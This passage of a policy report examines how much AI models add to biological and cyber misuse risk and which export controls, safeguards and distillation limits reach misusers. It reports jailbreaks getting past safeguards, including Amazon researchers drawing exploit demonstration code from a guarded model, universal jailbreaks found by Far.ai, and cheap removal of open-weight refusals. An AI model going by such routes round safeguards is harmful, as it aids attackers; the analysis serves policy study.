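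Developers can also look at more than one request at a time. For accounts it considers high-risk, OpenAI refuses a wider range of requests and has given its monitoring systems more context. A thousand sessions that attack one company after another should be easier to recognise than any one of them alone. But an attacker can spread the work over several accounts or several developers' models, as the man in Addis Ababa did with two, so no one company sees all of it.

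Use of open-weight models can sometimes be monitored too. Kimi K3 is too large for a home computer, so many users will rent it from a hosting company. Those companies could watch for misuse and close accounts, much as Anthropic does. Epoch AI's researchers spent more than $200,000 on attacks against two browsers without any provider refusing them, which suggests that few hosts are trying very hard to stop misuse.

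## What do available models add to biological risk?

A biological attack, unlike hacking, requires laboratory work, so a model with an expert's knowledge may not turn a novice into a capable attacker. The studies so far suggest that this requirement matters a good deal. Models from mid-2025 made novices more than three times as likely to answer hard biology questions correctly, but models from the same period made no significant difference to how many novices finished the work in a real laboratory.

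### From intent to attack

A would-be attacker has to plan the work, obtain materials and equipment, do the laboratory work, and then produce and release the agent, all without alerting anyone. A language model can supply only some of what the attacker needs.

| Stage | What it mainly requires | Where a language model could help | What it cannot supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Knowledge | Explaining published science, pointing out mistakes | A reliable check on its own errors |
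| Obtaining materials | Money and access | Explaining what a project needs | The materials, or a seller's trust |
| Laboratory work | Practised hands | Suggesting why a step failed | Practice |
| Production and release | Skill, equipment and organisation | General technical advice | Staff and premises |
| Secrecy throughout | Discipline and loyal accomplices | Replacing an expert the group would otherwise have to recruit | Discipline |

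The hands-on part of making a biological weapon is hard to learn from text. It depends on what biologists call tacit knowledge, which people pick up by watching and practising, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists but failed to cause mass casualties with biological agents. By contrast, the FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001 were sent by a single scientist at an American army laboratory, who already had the skill, the materials and the workplace.

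An attacker has to get through every stage, so the chances multiply. Suppose a novice has a 20 per cent chance of getting through each of four stages. The chance of getting through them all is

0.2⁴ = 0.0016,

or about 1 in 600. A model that doubles the chance at one stage doubles the total, to about 1 in 300. A model that doubles it at all four raises the total sixteenfold, to about 1 in 40. These numbers are invented, and someone who is good at one stage is probably good at the next. But they show why a big gain in knowledge may add little risk while the other stages stay hard, and why a smaller gain at every stage could add more.

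### Answering questions

The Virology Capabilities Test is a written test of practical problems from virology laboratories. The best model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on it, even within their own specialities, as Zhang, Knight and colleagues note in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). But a model's score doesn't show how much of its ability a novice can use.

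To find out, Zhang and colleagues gave computer-based biology tasks to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments. Ten came from fields such as philosophy and English, and they alternated between using models and using only the internet. The other 47 had science backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one long task, with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

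Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, a 4.16-fold increase in the odds of a correct answer (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 28 per cent, novices without them 5 per cent and experts 22 per cent. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, though the comparison somewhat favours the novices because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

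The exception was a long virology problem, for which the researchers gave every participant the published paper describing the method. Novices scored 58 per cent without models and 53 per cent with them, which is no real difference. This result is less reliable than the others because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help. Still, it suggests that a model helps novices less once they have the right source, because much of its value lies in finding that source.

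Models also tended to do better alone than when novices used them. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology research, the best model scored 61 per cent by itself, against 42 per cent for novices using models. Uplift could therefore grow without any improvement in the models' biological knowledge, if people learn to use models well or if models need less direction.

### Working in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of whether models help novices with hands-on laboratory work. In this randomised trial, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All of them could use the internet, and 77 chosen at random could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone had four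 hours' training in using models beforehand, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group had produced them.

The tasks imitated the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that is not known to cause disease. To succeed on the main measure, participants had to complete three of the tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

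Only 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) completed all three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without models (6.6 per cent). The difference is far from statistically significant, but with so few successes the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. At the 6.6 per cent rate they saw without models, the trial had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the rate to about 12 per cent, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling of the odds.

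The secondary results mostly lean towards a modest benefit:

- In cell culture, 69 per cent of the group with models succeeded, against 55 per cent of the other group (*P* = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 80 and 63 per cent, which is a significant difference.
- The group with models succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.
- A larger share of the group with models got through 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The exception was the final step of DNA assembly.
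- When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that models multiply the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4. The 95 per cent credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62.

The data are therefore compatible with no gain and with a gain of up to about 2.6-fold. The pooled estimate deserves less weight than the main result because the researchers chose the method only after seeing how few people succeeded.

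The models often gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells. For assembling DNA, they frequently produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, which a novice may not notice. Participants with and without models named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, presumably because videos can show physical technique. Those with models thought less of them at the end than in the second week, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped.

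It is unclear how far this result applies to a real attacker. The trial was easier than a real attack because it supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not require participants to combine them into a complete project. But participants also had only 156 hours in total, about a month of full-time work, and could not ask another person for help, which made it harder. Those with models got further through most of the steps, so more of them might have finished with more time.

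The trial is most informative about open-weight models, because the developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off. Participants therefore had roughly the access they would have had with a downloaded copy. But the trial tested models from mid-2025, and people can now download better ones. Its participants were also novices. A trained scientist has practical skills that novices lack and can more easily spot a wrong answer, so the same model might help a scientist more. Anthropic says that in 2026 it blocked scientists who had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*).

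### What developers conclude

In May 2025, Anthropic treated one of its models as a possible biological danger for the first time, because it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 could significantly help ordinary people make and use biological weapons. It had not shown that the model could do this, but as a precaution it tightened the security of the weights and added defences against jailbreaks. In *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?*, Adler (2025) took this as a warning that others would soon publish equally capable models without such protection. Adler, who had led tests for dangerous capabilities at OpenAI, also gave reasons why Anthropic might be wrong: few people want to commit mass murder with a pathogen, and materials may be a bigger obstacle than know-how.

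Anthropic has since become more definite, and now uses two thresholds. A model with "CB-1" capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon. A "CB-2" model could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 placed Mythos 5.1 at CB-1 and, "with some uncertainty", below CB-2. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 placed that model in the same range. It still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 was also below CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

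These judgements come from a company that sets the thresholds, can change them, runs most of the tests and sells the models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a revised threshold for novel weapons, so "below CB-2" may not mean the same thing in every document. However, the lower classification works against Anthropic's commercial interests, because it leads to safeguards that annoy paying customers. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent in August to reduce false alarms, but kept blocking areas such as virology and toxicology.

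The laboratory trial doesn't contradict the CB-1 finding, because it tested models about a year older and could have missed a moderate effect even in those. But no public trial has confirmed that a 2026 model can enable a novice to complete the laboratory work. The finding is best read as an informed judgement that the models probably do help.

### Willing to answer, able to help

GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of the hacking tasks that SaferAI could not finish that test. SaferAI also found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at biology and hacking tasks.

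The zero refusals may only mean that the model helps with ordinary science, since dual-use tasks have peaceful uses as well as harmful ones. CAISI asked more sensitive biology questions, and GLM-5.2 refused some of them. It answered fewer than the other Chinese models in the test, but far more than the American ones. Common jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. Neither the refusals nor the loss of detail would stop someone who ran a private copy and trained the refusals away.

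Neither result measures uplift. CAISI scored whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct, so a confident wrong answer would count as compliance. Wrong answers helped hold novices back in the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a plausible but misleading reply may obstruct a misuser better than a refusal, because a refusal prompts the person to look elsewhere.

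When models refuse, people have often got round the refusals easily. In the novice study, 89.6 per cent of participants with models showed no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. The Next Web reports that another non-profit, Far.ai, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The developer of a closed model can at least fix these flaws after release.

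Developers can also change a closed model to answer more questions or fewer. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks these changes with 542 prompts written by experts with doctorates, ranging from harmless biology to topics that SecureBio thinks developers should restrict. Between early October and early November, most scores for models from ten developers stayed flat, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37 per cent of harmless questions to 57 per cent. A single test of refusals therefore soon goes out of date for a closed model, and it may never have been informative for an open-weight one.

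GLM-5.2's ability is the better guide to what it adds. On olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology, it scored about 75 per cent in CAISI's tests, slightly behind GPT-5.5 at 79 and Mythos Preview at 83. It was much further behind at building browser exploits. Olympiad scores are weak evidence of ability to help with weapons, but together with SaferAI's result they make it very likely that GLM-5.2 knows at least as much biology as Claude Opus 4 did. If so, a model with the level of biological knowledge that first worried Anthropic has been free to download since June 2026, about 13 months after Opus 4 came out.

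### Biological design tools

Like language models, biological design tools could add to biological risk. These AI systems learn from data such as protein structures or genomes, and they predict how biological molecules behave or propose new ones. They can't explain laboratory work to a beginner, so they mainly help people who already know what to do with a design. That makes them more relevant to novel weapons than to known ones.

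A research team from the United States, Switzerland and Britain showed that AI could exploit weaknesses in DNA order screening, then helped to fix them. Defenders need the same tools to find such weaknesses and to develop drugs and vaccines, so a general ban would seriously hinder their work.

Many biological design tools need little computing power. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, in about eleven days on 64 of its third-generation AI chips. At full speed, those chips could have performed about 7.5 × 10²¹ operations in that time. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek V3, itself a cheap language model, took more than 400 times as many.

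The same chips have a total processing performance of about 126,000, or about 1 per cent of the 12-million threshold in the November 2026 American export rule on remote access. Eight H200s would have the same total. Toner had called chip controls useless against someone with eight GPUs in a basement, and for this kind of tool that is almost literally true.

The rule could affect the training of the largest design tools. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, trained its genome model Evo 2 on more than 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Those chips add up to over 30 million units, so the rule would apply to a Chinese company that wanted to rent a similar cluster abroad. But Arc published Evo 2's weights, so a developer in China can download them. As a precaution, Arc left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data, but this protects against misuse only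 until someone trains the model further on the missing data.

Governments could set lower limits for biology, as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI did. It required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences if the training used more than 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the general threshold of 10²⁶. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. AlphaFold 2 would have fallen below even the lower limit, and a limit low enough to cover it would also cover a great deal of ordinary research. So chip controls may slow the biggest projects, but they can do little about smaller tools or anything a developer has already published.

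### When export rules hinder safety testing

American export law covers know-how as well as chips, and it can obstruct the tests that reveal whether a model is dangerous. Experts test a model by asking it for help with each stage of making a weapon and recording its answers, some of which may contain information that the law controls. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing such information to a foreigner counts as exporting it to that person's country, even if both people work in the same American office. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel point out in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (2025) that many leading biosecurity experts come from Canada, Britain or the European Union.

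Approval can take a month or more, while developers under competitive pressure try to finish their tests within weeks. They can delay the release, leave out the foreign experts, or risk breaking the law. Competitors in other countries may not face this choice. Another rule forbids Americans anywhere from doing work that they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues think the rule shouldn't apply to honest testing, but they worry that researchers will hold back until the government confirms this. OpenAI complained to the White House in October 2025 that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing".

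Exemptions and multi-year approvals narrow the problem. The Commerce Department requires no licence to share certain biological know-how with nationals of countries in the Australia Group, whose 43 members cooperate against chemical and biological weapons and include most Western allies. But the harder cases fall under the State Department's rules on agents designed or modified for military use, which have almost no exceptions. Both sets of rules exempt published information, and both departments can issue approvals that last several years. Bloomfield and colleagues give no example of a developer that dropped a test because of the rules.

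They also acknowledge that export law can encourage testing. A developer might be responsible for an illegal export if its released model gives controlled information to foreign users, so it has a reason to find out beforehand what the model will reveal. They would keep the controls, but want clear official guidance and narrow exceptions for approved organisations that test models with foreign specialists.

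This shows that one form of technology denial can make models less safe, though none of it counts against chip controls, which are separate rules. The effect may be worst for Chinese models. China is not in the Australia Group, so American testers who found that a Chinese model gave dangerous biological advice would probably need a licence to show its developer the details, even though that developer is the one who could fix the next version.

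### What a short delay is worth

Most cyberattacks harm one organisation at a time. Victims can restore their systems from backups, and software companies can fix the flaw for everyone else. A contagious agent, however, keeps spreading after its release, and nobody can recall it. The World Health Organization estimates that the covid-19 pandemic led to about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. One deliberate attack on that scale would do more harm than many thousands of ransomware attacks.

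For that reason even a short delay could be valuable when an attack is unlikely. Suppose that dangerous open-weight models raise the yearly chance of such an attack by *r*, that technology denial delays those models by *d* years, and that an attack would kill *H* people. The expected number of deaths avoided is then roughly

*r* × *d* × *H*.

If *r* is 0.2 percentage points, *d* is four months and *H* is 15 million, the delay saves 10,000 lives on average. Nobody knows *r*, however. It could be close to zero, since the laboratory results don't rule that out and few people would want to start a pandemic, which could kill their own families and supporters. If *r* were a hundred times smaller, the same delay would save about 100 lives.

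Delay removes no larger a share of the total risk in biology than in hacking. Four extra months still remove only 4 of the 44 months of exposure in the earlier example. Those months matter more in biology because misuse could do much more harm in any one of them, and they matter even more if governments use the time to prepare vaccines and improve the screening of DNA orders.

But a delay helps only with capabilities that are not yet public. For known weapons, it is probably too late to get much of that benefit, since GLM-5.2 is already available and later models are better. Restricting China's chips could still keep future open-weight models from giving more reliable help. The clearest remaining target is the ability to replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons, which Anthropic judges its best models don't yet have. If a closed language model gains that ability in 2027, making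 open-weight models take longer to catch up would keep it from terrorists for some months more. If the ability comes from a small design tool instead, chip controls would hardly delay it.

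## Which controls reach the people who would misuse AI?

Governments can control more than chips. Before a dangerous capability reaches someone who would misuse it, a developer has to buy or rent computing power, train a model, store the weights, and sell access to the model or publish it. Controls on the early steps mostly affect the rival state, while controls on the last ones have much more effect on criminals, terrorists and lone individuals.

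| Control | What it blocks | Rival state | State-backed groups | Organised criminals | Terrorists and lone individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and chipmaking equipment | Large training runs | Directly | Through their sponsor | Indirectly | Indirectly |
| Rented computing | Large training runs abroad | Directly | Through their sponsor | Indirectly | Indirectly |
| Security and licensing of closed weights | Private copies without safeguards | Directly | Directly | Directly, though few could steal a copy | Directly, though hardly any could steal a copy |
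| Safeguards on hosted access | Harmful use of closed models | Partly, since it has other models | Partly | Until they switch to downloads | Until they switch to downloads |
| Limits on distillation | Copying a stronger model's abilities | Directly | Through their sponsor | Indirectly | Indirectly |
| Limits on publishing weights | Downloads of future models | Hardly, since private models remain | Hardly, if the sponsor shares | Directly | Directly |

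The control affects the misuser indirectly. It changes only which models other people train, so its effect on the misuser depends on what those people publish.

### Chips and rented computing

Chip controls apply before a model exists, and they need constant enforcement. In November 2026, the House Select Committee on China accused Beijing of using smuggling networks and large-scale fraud to get advanced semiconductors, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial-scale fraud* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security wants to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. But as of July, it had not added anyone to its export blacklist, the Entity List, since the previous October, the longest gap since 2008, S&P Global (2026) reports. Listing a company also doesn't always stop it from building models, since Z.ai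 is on the list and still produced GLM-5.3.

Renting chips used to be an obvious way round the controls. In 2025 the National Law Review pointed out that without the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, no American export control would restrict the sale of cloud computing. The November 2026 rule closes much of that gap for Chinese companies. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says the rule is meant to stop people from using data centres in third countries to escape the limits on shipping chips.

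That rule targets training, and its threshold is far too high to cover someone who only wants to run a model. Kimi K3's weights would fit on two servers with eight H200 chips each, which together have about 2 per cent of the processing performance that triggers the licence requirement. The rule also does not apply to a ransomware gang in Europe, which could rent as much computing power as it liked.

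To reach the gang, hosting companies would have to check who rents even small servers and watch for signs of an attack. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) favours a similar approach, calling for an end to export controls that don't work and more attention to the firms that provide access to models. Such checks would work best against people who can't afford their own hardware, which includes most lone individuals but not a successful gang.

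### Closed weights and the diffusion rule

Developers cannot monitor the use of a stolen or carelessly exported copy of a closed model, just as they cannot monitor the use of a downloaded open model. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the main American attempt to control where such copies could go, and it was unusually explicit about misuse. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) that better models would help malicious actors develop chemical or biological weapons, support powerful cyber operations and aid human rights abuses such as mass surveillance.

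The rule extended chip licensing to most of the world, with quotas for many countries and exceptions for allies. It set security conditions for storing the most advanced models abroad. It also required licences to send certain model weights to a broad set of countries, if the model was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Companies based in the United States and some allied countries could still move their weights without a licence, except to countries under an arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covered some weights that foreign developers produced using advanced chips made with American technology.

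Open-weight models were exempt because the bureau judged that, for the time being, the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks. Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B, then the largest well-known open-weight model, with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, less than half the threshold.

Under a second exemption, closed models needed no licence if they were less powerful than the best open-weight model, however much computation had gone into them. Restricting them would have achieved little when anyone could download a more powerful model. But the exemption also meant that control over any given capability would have lapsed once open-weight models caught up, which takes roughly three to eight months at the lags measured in 2026. In Toner's terms, the rule had a frontier target, so it could have slowed the spread of each new capability but not kept it from terrorists permanently.

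The threshold would have aged badly too. If the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, then a model that took 10²⁶ operations in January 2025 would take

10²⁶ ÷ 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁴

in January 2027. That is less than DeepSeek used for V3 in 2024.

None of this was tested, because the Trump administration announced just before the compliance date of 15 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. But the announcement did not repeal it. After a decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, the law firm Pillsbury advised that the rule was still legally in effect and that companies had to judge for themselves the risk of ignoring it. Commerce formally repealed the rule only on 19 November 2026, as Gayed (2026) notes in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*.

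Licences never did much to prevent theft, since a thief can take a model's weights without one. The people most able to steal a frontier model's weights work for states, so securing laboratories mainly hinders rival states and their hackers. Criminals benefit from poor security mainly if someone else steals the weights and then sells or leaks them.

### The June 2026 directive

While the administration was not enforcing the diffusion rule, it used export law against two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Both share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it, for defensive security work.

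Amazon researchers then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After the government learned of their report, Anthropic received a letter on 12 June from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, ordering it to obtain a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in News Times, 2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

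The order took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

The government described two different dangers. The letter cited a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But officials told Anthropic about the jailbreak, which would be just as useful to a criminal in Ohio as to a Russian intelligence officer. The law probably explains the difference. Export controls give the Commerce Department power over what reaches foreigners, so an order under them had to be about foreigners, even though the jailbreak wasn't specific to them.

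The severity of the flaw is also in dispute. Anthropic says that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the open-weight Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. If so, Chinese intelligence could already download anything the order kept from it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, though more than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter in its support. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, but he didn't give details.

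The White House suggested early on that the ban would be short. Its AI adviser, David Sacks, wrote that it hoped Anthropic would fix the safety problem and Fable would go back on general release (InfoQ, 2026). A second letter, on 26 June, let approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The list of approved organisations had over 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Fable 5 stayed off. Mythos 5 came back first, despite having fewer safeguards, because the government knew who would be using it.

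On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocks a larger number of harmless coding requests. According to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic had promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option to reimpose the controls. Fable 5 was back online worldwide on 1 July.

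The order's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the bureau had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests the bureau did not already have it. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

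The department regularly sends chip companies private letters like this one, telling them they need a licence to deal with a particular buyer. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented because it applied to every foreigner in the world. Kessler confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments did not have to approve it. He added that other companies now knew the bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models if they ignored the voluntary scheme for showing models to the government before release. By then, OpenAI had already restricted GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

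### Nationality as a proxy for intent

Suppose that a model has a million users, half of them foreign, and that one American user in 10,000 means harm. If foreigners are equally likely to mean harm, a ban on foreigners stops half the misusers and half the honest users, which is no better than banning half of all users at random. If foreigners are three times as likely to mean harm, the ban stops 150 misusers and misses the 50 who are American. It also locks out 499,850 honest users, or more than 3,300 for each misuser it stops.

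A ban like that could still be worth it if each misuser were likely to do enormous damage and had no alternative. But in June they had alternatives, at least for the abilities in Amazon's report.

The Commerce Department's order, as written, would have covered both of the best-documented attackers, the Chinese state hackers of 2025 and the man in Addis Ababa. But a nationality rule works only on people who are honest about their nationality or can't fake it. Anthropic did not offer Claude in China in 2025, and the Chinese hackers used it anyway.

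Many defenders obeyed the order. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy. Lawfare describes how competitors took advantage. The Japanese company Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and even Palantir, an American defence contractor, recommended open-weight models to customers who wanted to "control their fate". If customers follow that advice, more AI use will move to models that no developer can monitor, and misuse will be harder to detect.

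The measures that ended the dispute had little to do with nationality. The letter of 26 June relied on vetting organisations, and the settlement of 30 June relied on better safeguards and reporting. These measures are a better guide to a user's intent than nationality is, because they depend on who the user is known to be and what the user asks for.

Export law also has rules about purpose. For more than 30 years, anyone exporting American goods, software or technology has needed a licence if they know it will help someone make a missile or a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and exporters can't avoid the rule by deliberately not finding out. The rule that worries safety testers, which bars Americans from assisting such work, applies even if the model is foreign or open-weight.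 These rules are much better aimed at terrorists than a ban on foreigners is. But they don't cover a person acting entirely inside the United States with no foreigners involved, or a foreigner abroad who uses a foreign model. They also require someone to know or suspect the purpose, which a careful terrorist would hide.

For hosted models, much depends on how well developers judge requests. Anthropic deliberately blocks many that are probably innocent, so that a partly successful jailbreak is more likely to unlock something harmless than something dangerous. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others are also drafting a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. It measures how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily people can find it. If the government had applied the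 first measure in June, it would have checked whether foreigners could do the same things with Kimi K2.7 before cutting off their access.

### Distillation

Hosted access has another weakness, which has nothing to do with any single harmful request: a rival developer can use ordinary accounts to collect answers for distillation. In the simplest kind, the developer adjusts the weights *θ* of the new model so as to make the old model's answers as likely as possible:

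maximise Σ log *p*_θ(*y* | *x*),

where each *x* is a question, *y* is the stronger model's answer, and the sum runs over all the pairs that the developer has collected.

The new model is trained only on those pairs of prompts and answers, so the stronger model's filters, monitoring and account bans can't carry over to it. It could learn to imitate the stronger model's refusals, since those are answers too, but its developer can delete them from the collection before training. A developer in another country can therefore copy the stronger model's abilities without its safeguards.

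Blocking dangerous requests provides only limited protection. If a classifier blocks requests for attack code, the collection will still contain thousands of examples of other skills hackers need, such as reading unfamiliar programs, finding errors and carrying out long plans. A developer can then train the missing skills itself, as Z.ai did by training GLM-5.3 specifically to find software flaws.

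Large-scale collection of a model's answers is also hard to spot from any one account. A company with 5,000 accounts, each sending 200 programming questions a day, would collect a million answers daily, and each account would look like a busy programmer's. The stronger model's developer has to notice what connects the accounts, such as shared payment details, similar wording or the same intermediary. Better identity checks would help with this and would also hinder criminals.

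American officials say this has happened on a large scale. According to the *Joint Investigation Report*, published on 20 November 2026 by the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on China, federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest answers from American frontier models and copy their abilities. One of the report's headline findings is that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" comes from this.

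DeepSeek had rejected a similar charge in 2025, when OpenAI suspected it of training on ChatGPT's answers. DeepSeek's researchers said that they had not trained R1 to copy reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but that its base model had been trained on web pages, some of which contained AI-written text. That reply concerns one early model, so it can't settle an accusation about what several companies did later.

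The committees make two claims. The first is that Chinese companies harvested answers through false accounts, and American developers are in a position to have records that would show whether they did. The second is that much of Chinese progress depends on this harvesting, which is much harder to show. If the second claim is right, though, stopping distillation could lengthen the open-weight lag more than another round of chip controls would.

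### The House report on Chinese models

Most of the joint report is about American businesses that use Chinese models. Over seven months, the committees took evidence from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and from government agencies and AI developers. The committees found that Chinese open-weight models were already widespread in the American economy because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones. They compared the situation to Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that none of the three companies immediately responded to a request for comment.

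On misuse, the committees argue that China can no longer be assumed to be "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. They cite Anthropic's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, a model five months older. That lag is close to six months, and Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months for the same Chinese model. The report's stronger point is that someone could remove GLM-5.3's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, so they are no real obstacle to a gang.

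The report also describes an attack in late September and early October 2026, when an intruder broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. Citing public reports, the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner say the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China, powered by a DeepSeek model. The best-documented earlier break-ins relied on closed American models, so this one suggests that attackers are starting to switch, although it doesn't establish how much the DeepSeek model contributed.

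Few of the committees' proposals would have hindered that attacker. The committees want companies to know which models they are running, agencies and developers to share information about threats, and the government to punish illicit extraction. Sharing information could help the next bank. The committees also want an American open-weight model that can compete with the Chinese ones. Such a model is a sensible remedy for businesses worried about dependence on Beijing, but criminals could download it too.

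### Before and after publication

Almost none of the controls in the table can restrict model weights once they are published. Joe Khawam, a lawyer and Bloomfield's co-author on the paper about export law and biosecurity testing, argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that export controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints".

His argument implies that a government has to act earlier, while someone still holds something that others need, such as the chips for training, the answers a distiller wants to collect, or the weights before their owner publishes them. Acting before the weights are published is the most effective way to keep a model from criminals and terrorists, but it also faces the strongest objections.

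A ban on publishing model weights would face legal obstacles. Because export rules exempt published information, the ban would have to stop people from publishing at all. Courts call this prior restraint, and they are more suspicious of it than of almost any other limit on speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about the export of encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. Whether it also protects model weights is unsettled, because programmers write and read source code to exchange ideas, while weights are billions of numbers that nobody wrote and hardly anyone can interpret. The government could instead restrict conduct. CSET argues that rules against helping to build weapons raise no problem of prior restraint, because they apply to what a person does with a model rather than to the model itself.

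An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, which would destroy the openness that makes such models useful. It predicts that the controls would stifle innovation at home while doing little about foreign risks. They would also do little about misuse by Americans.

A country that restricted open-weight releases alone would also achieve little. On Raschka's figures for December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind the frontier and the best American one about six. If Washington banned American companies from publishing weights, the open-weight lag would still be three months, because criminals could use the Chinese model. Extending the lag beyond six months would require restrictions in both countries and in any other country whose developers were close behind.

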